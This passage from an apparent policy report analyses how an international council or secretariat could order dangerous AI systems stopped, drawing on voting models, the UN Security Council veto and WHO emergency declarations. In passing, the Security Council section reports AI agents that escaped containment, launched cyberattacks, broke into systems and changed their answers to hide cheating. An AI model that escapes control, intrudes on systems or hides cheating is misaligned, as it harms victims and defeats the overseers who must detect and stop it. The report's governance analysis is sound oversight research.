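The time available also supports requiring many governments to agree before a restart. In the model, four agreements take 30.8 hours on average, which is far too long for many intrusions but short compared with the 19 days that Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable. The rule should probably not require unanimity, though, because a government could then refuse to let the port system restart until its own ports got priority or the developer handed over trade secrets. Buchanan and Tullock expected such bargaining to make agreement almost impossible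 in a group of any size. Even a four-of-five rule gives a lot of power to the last members to agree, particularly if one of the five refuses from the start.

### Repeated false alarms

The calculation above treats each needless stop as a separate, fixed loss, but needless stops add up over a year and may change how people respond. If monitoring tools raised one false alarm a week, a council in which any one member can order a stop would shut the ports down needlessly about twelve times a year. Requiring two votes would reduce that to about once a year, and requiring three would reduce it to about once in seventeen years. If one alarm in ten is real, about two-thirds of the stops ordered by single members would be needless, compared with 17% with two votes and 1% with three.

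After a dozen needless shutdowns, port operators would start keeping a way to bypass the next one. Host states would want to examine each order before obeying it, which would make the council only an adviser in Buchanan and Keohane's sense. If host states came to ignore one order in five, single-member stops would halt at most 80% of real emergencies, well below the 99.1% that requiring three votes achieves when everyone complies and there is no deadline. With the 28-hour deadline, however, single-member stops would still do slightly better, at 79% against 72%. False alarms therefore weaken the case for a very low threshold most when there is time to gather a second or third vote.

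The harm done by each false alarm also matters. A dozen false alarms a year might be tolerable if operators can halt one function of the port system for a few hours and then resume, but not if every stop leaves food rotting in thirty countries.

### A member who stops a rival's system

A low threshold also invites abuse. If any one member can order a stop, a government can switch off a competitor's system whenever that suits it, without evidence. Buchanan and Tullock describe the same incentive in a town where any resident can have the road outside their home repaired at public expense. Each resident gets the whole benefit and pays only part of the cost, so the town repairs too many roads. A state that stops a rival's AI system may lose almost nothing, since the rival bears most of the losses.

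To test how much protection a few extra votes give, we assume that one of the five members always votes to stop this rival's system. In the last two columns, the host state also always refuses, which leaves three members who judge honestly.

| Votes needed to stop, out of five | False alarms that lead to a stop, with one hostile member | Real emergencies stopped, with a hostile member and a refusing host | False alarms that lead to a stop, with a hostile member and a refusing host |
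|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 18.5% | 99.9% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 72.9% | 0.01% |
| 5 | almost none | 0% | 0% |

Requiring two votes for a stop works best when all members are honest, but it gives little protection against a hostile government, which can keep raising alarms. After five false alarms, that government would have about a 64% chance of having found a second vote, or 54% if the host state always refuses. Requiring a majority of three protects much better. If the host always refuses, its vote and the hostile member's cancel out, and the honest members decide by a majority among themselves. Three votes take longer to gather than two, so a council that expects this kind of rivalry has to accept missing some fast emergencies. A majority of three would also be weaker if the hostile member had an ally, because the two would need only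 one honest member to make a mistake.

Unequal thresholds for stopping and restarting can also let a minority keep a system off for good. In a council of five that needs two votes to stop a system and four to restart it, the two governments that ordered the stop can block any restart, because only three others remain. In general, if a council of *n* members needs *s* votes to stop and *r* to restart, the members who did not vote for the stop can restart the system by themselves only if *r* is no larger than *n* − *s*. In the example, that means a restart threshold of at most three. In the model, lowering the threshold from four to three raises the chance of approving an unsafe restart from 0.003% to 0.12%. This added risk seems acceptable for denying two rivals permanent control over somebody else's system, though it would be higher if the members all relied on the same report.

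Buchanan and Tullock suggest that charging people for what they use, or adopting general rules that do not single anyone out, can substitute for requiring wider agreement. A council might discourage abuse without raising its voting threshold by making governments share the losses from a stop that turns out to be needless, or by requiring that a stop on one system cover similar systems in the countries that voted for it. Both measures also deter honest governments. A small country that sees a real danger may keep quiet if a mistake would cost it a year's budget, and a government may hesitate to stop one developer's flawed system if it must also stop similar systems at home that may not share the flaw. Another option is to give the power to stop to one named official instead of to every member. In the road example, Buchanan and Tullock expect a single commissioner to cost the average taxpayer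 less than letting every resident order repairs.

States may not agree on such rules. Buchanan and Tullock assume that people choosing a constitution don't know whether they will later be on the winning or losing side, which gives everyone a reason to want fair rules. They concede that this assumption fails if permanent coalitions are easy to predict and one of them is already dominant. States that host the largest AI developers can predict quite well that most stop orders would apply to them. They have reason to demand a high threshold for a stop and a low one for a restart, the reverse of what the error rates justify. Countries that only use the systems have the opposite interest.

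## The Security Council and the veto

The United Nations Security Council is the closest existing equivalent to the council of thirty in the port example. Its decisions can bind every UN member state, and it has been voting in emergencies for eighty years. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have permanent seats, and the General Assembly elects ten other countries for two-year terms.

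Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, the Security Council decides procedural matters, such as a change to the agenda, by nine votes out of fifteen. Substantive decisions also need nine votes, but any permanent member can block one by voting against it. In practice, the Council does not treat a permanent member's abstention or absence as a veto. Article 28 requires the Council to be able to function continuously, so every member must keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times. Ambassadors can therefore meet within hours, though instructions from their capitals may take longer.

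In the earlier model, where each member takes 24 hours on average to agree, the Council takes an average of 20.8 hours to gather nine votes from its fifteen members. If it also had to wait for all five permanent members to agree, the average would be 54.9 hours. An undecided permanent member can spare the others that extra wait by abstaining, but one that objects blocks the decision however quickly the others vote.

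In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, any member of the council could block action, which often led to deadlock. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) traces the UN's narrower rule, which gave a veto only to the great powers, to the Yalta Conference of February 1945. The League had faltered without the United States, so the founders wanted every great power in the UN. Those powers also expected their armed forces to take part in enforcement, and they refused to be bound by decisions they had not agreed to. When smaller countries objected at the San Francisco conference, the US senator Tom Connally warned them that defeating the veto would mean tearing up the Charter, and then tore up his copy of the draft.

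### Fast votes and blocked votes

The Council can act within a day. On 25 June 1950, the day North Korea invaded the South, the Council called for an end to the fighting and a North Korean withdrawal. Two days later, it recommended that member states help South Korea repel the attack. The Soviet Union would presumably have vetoed both resolutions, but its ambassador had been boycotting the Council since January because the Nationalist government on Taiwan still held China's seat. After he returned in August, the Council could do little more about the war.

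When Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the Council demanded a withdrawal the same day, by 14 votes to none, with Yemen not taking part. This time no permanent member was absent, but the Cold War was ending, and according to Security Council Report, Moscow cast no vetoes between March 1984 and April 1994. Iraq stayed in Kuwait despite the vote. The Council imposed sanctions within days and authorised force in November, and a US-led coalition ended the occupation in February 1991, almost seven months after the Council first demanded a withdrawal.

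The vote on Ukraine came almost as quickly, on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion. SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2022) records eleven votes in favour of the draft resolution, Russia's vote against, and abstentions by China, India and the United Arab Emirates. Russia's veto alone defeated the draft, and a faster procedure would not have changed the outcome.

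Permanent members use the veto to protect allies as well as themselves. Since the war in Syria began in 2011, Russia has vetoed 18 draft resolutions on it, ten of them together with China. By August 2015, the war had killed more than 250,000 people. The United States has used its veto most often on behalf of Israel, and it blocked drafts on the war in Gaza in June and September 2025. The Council can therefore be unable to act against a country without a permanent seat if one of the five permanent members protects it.

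Some vetoes delay a decision instead of ending it. On 8 July 2022, Russia vetoed the renewal of a scheme for bringing aid across the border into Syria, although 13 members voted in favour by SCProcedure's count. Within days, the members had agreed on a version Russia could accept. Russia argues that the veto should push members towards compromises of this kind. It may work that way in some negotiations over aid, but a compromise reached after several days is of little use if an AI system is stealing passwords in the meantime.

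The Council can also fail without any veto. In April 1994, two weeks into the genocide in Rwanda, it voted to cut the UN force there to about 270 people. On 17 May it authorised a force of 5,500, but few of the additional troops arrived before the killing ended in July. No permanent member had vetoed a larger force. The governments that could have sent troops did not want to, and a different voting rule would not have changed that. Security Council Report nevertheless includes Rwanda among the conflicts where the veto, or the threat of it, limited what the Council could do.

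### How often members use the veto

SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes up to 7 April 2026. It leaves out two cast in private meetings because the official record does not name the countries responsible. Three more vetoes by the end of October brought the total to 323. On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed a US draft for a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions on Iran, which had returned in 2025 through a procedure designed so that a veto could not block it. Massoud (2026) reported in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* that the draft had 11 votes in favour and two abstentions. On 30 October, Russia vetoed a US draft on Western Sahara.

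| Permanent member | Vetoes up to 30 October 2026 | Most recent veto |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 158 | 30 October 2026 |
| United States | 94 | 18 September 2025 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 23 December 1989 |
| China | 23 | 17 September 2026 |
| France | 18 | 23 December 1989 |

From 2015 to 2024, permanent members cast 47 vetoes, at about three times the yearly rate of the previous 25 years. These counts only roughly measure how often the veto prevents action. They omit drafts that sponsors dropped because they expected a veto, and they include some that sponsors knew would fail but put to a vote to embarrass the opposing country.

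A veto can end an existing arrangement, as it did in Western Sahara. The UN mission there needed a new mandate by 31 October. Eleven of the fifteen members backed a US draft to extend it, according to Deutschlandfunk's *UNO-Friedenseinsatz im Westsahara-Konflikt vor dem Aus* (2026). The dispute was over Morocco's plan for the territory, which the draft made central. Russia proposed a plain one-year extension, which got three votes. The Council adopted neither text, so the mandate lapsed.

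A veto thus favours whatever happens when the Council decides nothing. If the Council has ordered an AI system to stop with no end date, any permanent member can keep it off by vetoing the restart. If the order has an end date, any permanent member can let it lapse by vetoing an extension, even if engineers have not found a way to fix the fault.

### Ties among diplomats

Formal rules explain only part of why some responses are faster than others. In *Time to React* (2014), the political scientist Heidi Hardt compared how long international organisations took to respond to crises, and interviewed ambassadors about how they reached decisions. She attributes much of the variation to informal ties among diplomats. Ambassadors who know and trust one another can find out privately what each government would accept and deal with most objections before the formal meeting starts.

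If Hardt is right, a council on AI would gain from having permanent delegates who meet even when nothing is wrong. Delegates who first met during an intrusion would use part of the time budget working out whom to believe. Trust is hard to separate from agreement, though, because diplomats get on more easily when their governments want similar things. Good relations also can't help much once a government has told its ambassador to vote no.

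### Taking a blocked question to the Assembly

The deadlock over Korea led the General Assembly to seek a way around the veto. Its resolution of 3 November 1950, known as Uniting for Peace, lets the Assembly take up a threat to peace when disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from acting. Nine members of the Council can refer the question, and nobody can veto the referral because it counts as procedure. A majority of the Assembly can also start the process. An emergency session can open within 24 hours, and its recommendations need two-thirds of the members present and voting.

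Two days after Russia's veto on 25 February 2022, the Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly, its first such referral since 1982. On 2 March, five days after the veto, the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to adopt a resolution deploring Russia's aggression. Five days would be too slow for an AI intrusion, but it could be fast enough for a faulty model that people were only beginning to misuse.

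Russia had no legal duty to obey the result. Under the Charter, the Assembly can discuss threats to peace and make recommendations, while UN members promise to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Uniting for Peace is only an Assembly resolution, so it could not give the Assembly powers it lacks under the Charter. Scholars still disagree about whether its boldest use, the Assembly's February 1951 call for states to assist the UN's military action in Korea, added anything to what the Council had already decided.

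Recommendations can still have practical effects when other countries can act on them without the target's cooperation. In November 2022, the Assembly recommended a register of the damage Russia had caused in Ukraine, and the Council of Europe set one up six months later. If the Assembly recommended stopping an AI system, governments could order their own ports and banks to disconnect from it. They would have broad political support, which might matter to a small country worried about retaliation. But the system would keep running on its developer's computers unless the host state shut it down.

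A newer rule is meant to make vetoes politically harder to cast. Since April 2022, the Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the same subject. The country that cast the veto may speak first. It does not have to explain itself, though every country that had cast a veto up to March 2026 chose to speak. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that the meeting on the Iran veto took place on 1 October 2026. That was exactly ten working days after the veto. The Rio Times' *Russia Faces UN Assembly Over Sahara Veto* points out that such a debate cannot overturn the vote.

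The rule has not visibly restrained permanent members. They blocked seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza probably explain much of that, and nobody can say how many vetoes they would have cast without the debates. Still, a government willing to use its veto to protect its leading AI company in an emergency would probably not be deterred by a debate two weeks later.

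### The Council's meeting on AI

The Security Council had debated AI before, but its meeting on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting after the summer's incidents. It argued that AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In this view, AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

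Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council's members that the dangers were "real and imminent". Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that he described agents that had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. Bengio also rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice, saying they could decide to slow down. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that badly managed AI could threaten all of humanity. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

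The speakers' proposals mostly concerned information and standards. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Altman wanted fast reporting and secure channels for warning governments and critical infrastructure operators, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify compliance. These measures would not give anyone the power to order a stop, but they could save more time than a faster vote in a case like the Medicare break-in, where detection and warning together took almost three months.

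If the Security Council halted a whole class of models during an attack, it might also disable the victims' defences. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said his company had used a Chinese AI model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July because comparable American tools had tighter restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

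Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Council that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control" over superintelligence, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He added that rapid progress did not justify a pause or new global structures. He urged each country to pass its own laws instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*.

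Kratsios had said much the same a year earlier, when he rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" (Klare 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). The repetition suggests a settled policy, at least under this president. It may not outlast him, since the Stimson Center observed that the United States took a different tone when it hosted an earlier Council debate on AI, less than a year before the 2025 statement.

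China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a global governance system to be set up as soon as possible, with technical standards and emergency response measures. He accused certain major powers of using monopoly to keep their technological lead. China sounds much more open to an international authority than the United States does, but CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026) reports that Fu wanted the system to rest on consensus. If consensus also governed emergency decisions, any participant, including China, could block a stop order for one of its own systems.

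Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide on its own controls, with any dialogue between governments to proceed by consensus, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. France asked for common rules under the UN. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the United Kingdom supported rigorous testing, more openness from companies, and a single set of global principles and standards. Neither the French nor the British position amounts to support for a body that can shut systems down. Of the five permanent members, France and the United Kingdom have also gone the longest without using a veto, so their support does little to solve the problem of vetoes by the other three.

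### If the company's home state has a veto

Suppose that an American company's AI system is breaking into banks in twenty countries and the US government will not stop it. The other fourteen members of the Security Council vote for a binding order to shut the system down, but the United States vetoes the order. China could likewise veto an order against a Chinese system. Reuters describes these two countries as the dominant players in AI development, so the Council would be unable to order the shutdown of many of the most capable systems if their governments objected.

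Article 27 of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully. But this duty does not cover coercive measures under Chapter VII, where an enforceable stop order would most naturally belong. Members have also largely ignored the duty. Security Council Report cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, and one scholar's list of 16 failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. The United States could also argue that it was not a party, because the dispute was between the banks and a private company.

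If the host state agrees that the system is dangerous, it can usually act without the Council. In June 2026, the US government got Fable 5 withdrawn in about a day. A Council resolution might still help by requiring other countries to shut down copies on their territory or stop supplying the developer with computers. But a binding order to stop the original system would be available mainly when the host state was already willing to stop it.

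The Council could in principle be more useful against a developer in a country that has no permanent seat and no permanent member to protect it. That would improve safety, but it would also let the strongest countries halt weaker countries' systems while exempting their own. Governments subject to such orders would have good reason to doubt that the Council was normatively legitimate, even if a particular order was justified.

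Permanent members could promise not to use the veto in AI emergencies, but similar efforts for mass atrocities are a discouraging precedent. A French and Mexican proposal that the five refrain from vetoes in such cases has the support of 107 countries, and 130 have joined a similar code of conduct. France backs both and the United Kingdom backs the code, but China, Russia and the United States have joined neither. In 2001 an international commission proposed a weaker promise that would have applied only where a permanent member's vital interests were not at stake. With an exception like that, a government determined to keep its lead in AI could call almost any stop order a threat to its vital interests. Removing the veto from the Charter would require the consent of all five permanent members.

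There is still a case for letting powerful states keep a veto. The great powers of 1945 would not have joined the UN without one, and the US statement makes it hard to imagine Washington joining an AI authority that could overrule it. An authority without the United States and China would have little control over the systems that matter most. Trying to enforce a stop against either of them could also start a conflict worse than the emergency. On this argument, the veto is a concession that brings the main host states into the authority, where they at least have to hear the evidence.

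Even then, developers should not build systems that accept stop orders only from a council with such a rule. If the Security Council were the sole principal of an American system, Russia or China could veto a stop that the US government wanted, and the US would lose a power it used successfully in June. The company and the host state would need to keep their own means of stopping the system. An international order would then be an additional way to stop it, and a deadlock in the Council could not prevent the company or the host state from acting.

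## Letting a secretariat act first

States that expect to be deadlocked in an emergency can agree beforehand that an official will decide for them. *International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) distinguishes two ways an international organisation gains authority over its members. Governments can pool authority by accepting that a majority of them can bind the rest, or delegate it by letting the organisation's staff, its secretariat, take decisions without a vote.

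### Why states delegate, and what can go wrong

Letting a secretariat act first is attractive mainly for its speed, but a single decision-maker is not always faster than a group. In the earlier model, a five-member council that needs three votes stops 72% of real emergencies within 28 hours. A single official as accurate and as slow as one of those governments would stop only 62%, because nobody can stand in for her when she takes too long. If she were on duty with the evidence in front of her and decided in four hours on average, she would stop 90%. To stop more emergencies than the council, she would have to average less than about 18 hours. At any speed, she would also mistake 5% of harmless events for emergencies, compared with 0.12% for the council, because no colleague has to agree with her.

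Expertise can recover some of that accuracy. A secretariat can employ engineers to read developers' logs full time, which thirty foreign ministries could hardly do separately. Its head also answers to all the members, so a host state may find her orders easier to accept than those of a group of rivals.

States risk appointing an official who does more than they wanted. Scholars of delegation call this agency slack and, according to Kreuder-Sonnen, attribute it to gaps in the official's mandate and to specialists knowing more than the governments that supervise them. If an official halts the port system and nothing bad happens, the governments can't easily tell whether the halt prevented a disaster or was unnecessary.

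An official who depends on governments for her budget and her next term may also do too little, because she has reason to wait until so many of them want action that nobody can blame her for acting. Delay is harder to punish than exceeding a mandate, because an official who is still gathering information has broken no rule.

### How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

The head of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has had the power to declare emergencies for almost two decades. That power comes from the International Health Regulations, which the member states adopted on 23 May 2005 and which took effect on 15 June 2007, according to *International Health Regulations (2005)* from Bahrain's Ministry of Health. *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization’s International Health Regulations (2005)* traces earlier versions to an 1851 conference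 at which European states tried to agree on how to fight cholera.

A government that detects an unusual outbreak has 48 hours to assess it and another 24 to notify WHO if it might concern other countries. WHO can also follow up reports from doctors or newspapers without waiting for a notification, and the government concerned then has 24 hours to give a first reply.

The Director-General, who heads the secretariat, next considers whether the outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The Director-General consults the affected country, but its government has no veto, and the procedure continues if the two still disagree after 48 hours.

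An Emergency Committee of outside experts then gives its opinion. The Director-General chooses the members from a standing list, and at least one should be an expert nominated by the affected country. The Director-General makes the final decision and can go against the committee's advice.

A declaration comes with temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers or keeping borders open. They lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. The regulations define them as non-binding advice. A government that goes further than WHO recommends, say by closing its border, may have to explain why, but WHO cannot penalise it. *The Race for COVID-19 Vaccines* points out that WHO has no political or legal power to enforce compliance, and that many states departed from its guidance during the pandemic.

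Advice can still influence governments when it is not binding. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, WHO recommended that the heads of government of the affected countries declare national emergencies. *Public Health Emergencies and Constitutionalism Before COVID-19* treats this influence as significant because declaring an emergency is one of the central acts of a sovereign state.

If a government used all the time it is allowed and then disagreed with the Director-General, five days could pass before the committee was consulted. An authority over AI that copied the health procedure exactly would be too slow for an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, though it might be fast enough for a faulty model or a worrying training run.

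### Five outbreaks

#### SARS, 2003

WHO first acted as an emergency authority before it had the power to do so. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new form of pneumonia, appeared in southern China in November 2002. Under the rules at the time, WHO could publish only information that the affected country had approved. Kreuder-Sonnen describes this as an effective veto for each member over news of its own outbreaks. China reported the disease to WHO on 11 February 2003 but kept withholding important information.

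The Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, issued a worldwide alert on 12 March. On 2 April, WHO advised travellers to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and neighbouring Guangdong. It later extended the advice to ten areas in all, including parts of Canada, and publicly criticised China's handling of the outbreak. No member state had authorised any of this, and China objected fiercely. The Washington Post wrote afterwards that WHO "gave orders that no one wanted to be the first to disobey". The disease infected 8,096 people and killed 774 before WHO declared it contained in July.

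Brundtland acted without a mandate, and states generally acquiesced. Kreuder-Sonnen observes that the measures burdened China and Canada but protected other powerful states from infection without placing any burden on them. An official who stopped an American AI system without a mandate could not count on the same general acquiescence.

#### H1N1 influenza, 2009

On 18 April 2009, the United States reported two cases of a new H1N1 influenza virus, soon known as swine flu. Director-General Margaret Chan convened the committee only a week later and declared the first emergency under the new regulations that same day. On 11 June, she raised the alert to pandemic, the highest phase on a separate scale for influenza.

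The pandemic announcement activated contracts under which governments had promised to buy vaccines and drugs. Vabulas (2020), in *Christian Kreuder-Sonnen. 2019. Emergency Powers of International Organizations*, recounts that when the disease turned out to be relatively mild, critics attacked WHO for secrecy and for being too close to the companies that profited. WHO had kept the names of most committee members secret, so outsiders could not check them for conflicts of interest. In 2011, a panel of outside experts found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised WHO's lack of openness. Researchers later estimated that the virus had killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, so it is debatable whether WHO overreacted.

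The contracts gave a non-binding announcement much of the force of an order, because governments had agreed in advance to spend money once WHO made it. Ports and banks could similarly commit in their contracts to disconnect an AI system if an international official issues a warning. The official would need no power over the host state, but a mistaken warning would be expensive in every country with such contracts.

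#### Ebola, 2014

The same Director-General was far slower five years later. WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014, and within weeks the virus had also reached Liberia. In June, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the epidemic was out of control. Chan did not convene the Emergency Committee until 6 August. She declared an emergency two days later, by which time more than 900 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000.

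Internal messages made public in 2015 showed WHO officials worrying in June that a declaration might anger the affected countries and damage their economies. An independent panel concluded the same year that the delay was unjustifiable. This is a clear case of officials who had the power to act but waited for political cover. The backlash over swine flu may have made Chan more cautious, but WHO had also cut its budget and emergency staff since then, so nobody can say how much of the delay came from fear of another false alarm.

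#### COVID-19, 2020

WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus asked the Emergency Committee for advice on 22 and 23 January 2020. Its members were almost evenly split, and he did not declare an emergency. By the time he declared one on 30 January, confirmed cases had risen from about 580 to more than 7,800.

Thus the committee, which might have made the decision more accurate, delayed it by about a week, partly because its members had to choose between declaring a full emergency and declaring nothing. Some of them asked for an intermediate level of alert. An independent review in 2021 concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January, but it was at least as critical of the many governments that waited through most of February to see how the disease would develop. Their inaction after the declaration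 delayed the response by about a month.

#### Mpox, 2022

In May 2022, mpox, a viral disease previously found mainly in Africa, began spreading elsewhere. On 13 May, the United Kingdom reported cases with no link to travel. Tedros convened the committee on 23 June, and most of its members advised against declaring an emergency. When it met again on 21 July, nine members still opposed a declaration and six supported one. Two days later, Tedros declared an emergency anyway.

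This was the first time a Director-General had gone ahead without the committee's support, and it shows that an official can break an impasse among advisers in two days. It is a weaker example of speed, because Tedros had followed the committee's advice in June, and reported cases grew from about 3,000 to more than 16,000 between the two decisions.

| Outbreak | Official report reached WHO | Expert committee first met | First emergency measure | Days from report to measure |
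|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 11 February 2003 | no such committee existed | travel advice, 2 April 2003 | 50 |
| H1N1 | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | declaration, 25 April 2009 | 7 |
| Ebola | 23 March 2014 | 6 August 2014 | declaration, 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 22 January 2020 | declaration, 30 January 2020 | 30 |
| Mpox | 13 May 2022 | 23 June 2022 | declaration, 23 July 2022 | 71 |

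The four declarations took between 7 and 138 days under the same procedure. In each case, the Director-General announced the decision within two days of the committee's last meeting. The delay came from waiting to convene the committee and, for COVID-19 and mpox, also from waiting to reconvene it. The Director-General chose when to convene it. Letting an official act first therefore allowed quick action in 2009 but did little to guarantee it in 2014.

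The comparison is rough, because evidence builds up faster in some outbreaks than in others. Still, both recent Directors-General seemed to react to criticism of their previous decision. Chan was attacked for acting too soon, and then acted very late. Critics said Tedros had been too slow over COVID-19, and he later overrode his advisers. An official in charge of stopping AI systems would probably be just as sensitive to the last mistake, whether it was acting too soon or too late.

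### New health rules and the American exit

According to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*, the more than 190 countries party to WHO's regulations agreed on amendments on 1 June 2024, after COVID-19 and two years of negotiation. The amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025 for every country that had not rejected them in time.

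The Director-General can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a new highest level of alert. MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) lists the threat of spread across borders and the threat to the capacity of health systems among the conditions. The new level would not have made the committee's choice easier in January 2020, when it was stuck on whether to declare any emergency at all. It may, however, persuade governments to take a later warning more seriously. Recommendations remain non-binding at both levels.

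The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. Its Department of Health and Human Services claimed in *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) that the amendments would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions worldwide. That is wrong, because WHO can only recommend such measures. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and secretary of state Marco Rubio also objected to interference with the country's "national sovereign right to make health policy", as quoted in The Standard's *Trump pulls US from World Health pandemic reforms*.

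Italy and Israel also rejected the amendments, according to *U.S. Rejects International Health Regulations Championed by Biden, With Italy and Israel* by C-Fam, an advocacy group that welcomes such rejections. The South Centre (2025), a research body set up by developing countries, called the rejections misguided and attributed them mainly to concerns about national sovereignty.

By then the United States was already leaving WHO altogether. President Trump began the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Director-General can still declare an emergency, but the withdrawal leaves WHO with less money and weaker ties to one of the countries best able to respond.

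Emergency powers explain only part of this quarrel. When Trump first tried to leave WHO in 2020, he accused it of deferring to China and reacting too slowly, which is a complaint that it did too little. His 2025 order cited the handling of COVID-19, political influence by other members, and what he considered unfair American payments. Kennedy objected to the amendments partly over speech, saying they opened the door to the "propaganda, and censorship" of the pandemic years, according to The Hill's *US rejects amendments to WHO international health regulations*.

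In April 2024, several members of Israel's parliament objected directly to delegation, writing to the government that WHO could gain broad powers to intervene in the country's policies without a vote or an appeal. But *IHR amendments and the “pandemic agreement” an Israeli perspective* also attributes the hostility to the war in Gaza and to a belief that WHO sided with the Palestinians.

Emergency powers seem to have given people who already distrusted WHO something specific to attack, and making the powers only advisory did little to prevent this. An AI authority that could only make recommendations might also be accused of taking over national policy, and it would be unable to stop anything. Still, nearly all of WHO's members accepted the amendments. Many would probably have balked if the Director-General had gained the power to close their airports, which is closer to what an order to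 stop an AI system would do.

### The Secretary-General and the Congo

The UN Secretary-General can start an emergency process without waiting for a government. Under Article 99 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General can bring to the Security Council any matter that he or she thinks may threaten international peace, but the Council still decides what to do. António Guterres invoked Article 99 over the war in Gaza on 6 December 2023. Two days later, the United States vetoed a draft resolution calling for a ceasefire, although 13 of the 15 members had voted for it.

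In the Congo in 1960, the Council also put the Secretary-General in charge of the response. The country became independent from Belgium on 30 June. Within two weeks its army had mutinied, Belgian troops had intervened, and the province of Katanga had declared its own independence. The Congolese government asked the UN for help, and Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld used Article 99 on 13 July to call the Council together.

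The Council voted early the next morning, by eight votes to none with three abstentions. The Soviet Union voted in favour. The resolution called on Belgium to withdraw and authorised Hammarskjöld to take "the necessary steps", in consultation with the Congolese government, to provide military assistance until the country's own forces could do their job. The first UN troops landed on 15 July, two days after the alarm was raised, a response time that compares well with anything WHO has done.

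The resolution passed so quickly because it left open the hard questions of whether UN troops could use force against Katanga and whom they should consult if the government split. The government did split on 5 September, when President Joseph Kasavubu and Prime Minister Patrice Lumumba each announced the other's dismissal. UN officials closed the airports and the national radio station to prevent fighting. They meant these measures to be neutral, but the closures hurt Lumumba more because they cut him off from supporters and from Soviet aircraft, while Kasavubu could still broadcast from Brazzaville, across the river.

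The Soviet Union, which supported Lumumba, now regarded Hammarskjöld as an agent of the West. It vetoed a Council resolution supporting the operation, but an emergency session of the General Assembly backed Hammarskjöld on 20 September by 70 votes to none. Three days later, Nikita Khrushchev proposed replacing the Secretary-General with three people, one each from the Western, communist and neutral countries.

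If all three had had to agree, each bloc would have gained a veto over how the UN carried out decisions, in addition to the great powers' veto over making them. The office could no longer have acted faster than the Council. Most governments saw this and did not support the plan. Hammarskjöld stayed in office until he died in a plane crash in September 1961, and the members appointed a single successor, U Thant. The Soviet Union still had an easier way to protest, which was to refuse to pay for the operation, and France refused too.

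Khrushchev's complaint still had some merit. Members had agreed to send help, and an official then made choices that affected who governed the country. A vaguely worded mandate to contain a dangerous AI system could cause the same problem. Suppose an official may take "the necessary steps" and two companies, each backed by a government, blame each other's agents for an attack. If the official cut off one company first, that might decide a commercial rivalry, but the attack might continue if neither was cut off. A mandate that named the permitted measures would take longer to negotiate, but states could do that before any emergency. A draft AI agreement, for example, spells out emergency powers for a director-general.

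### The Emergency Platform

More than sixty years after the Congo resolution, Guterres asked for a much smaller standing power and did not get it. In 2021 he proposed an Emergency Platform for "complex global shocks", events like COVID-19 that severely disrupt much of the world and spread across sectors. The United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023) proposes that the General Assembly give the Secretary-General standing authority to convene governments, UN agencies, banks, companies and experts when such a shock occurs.

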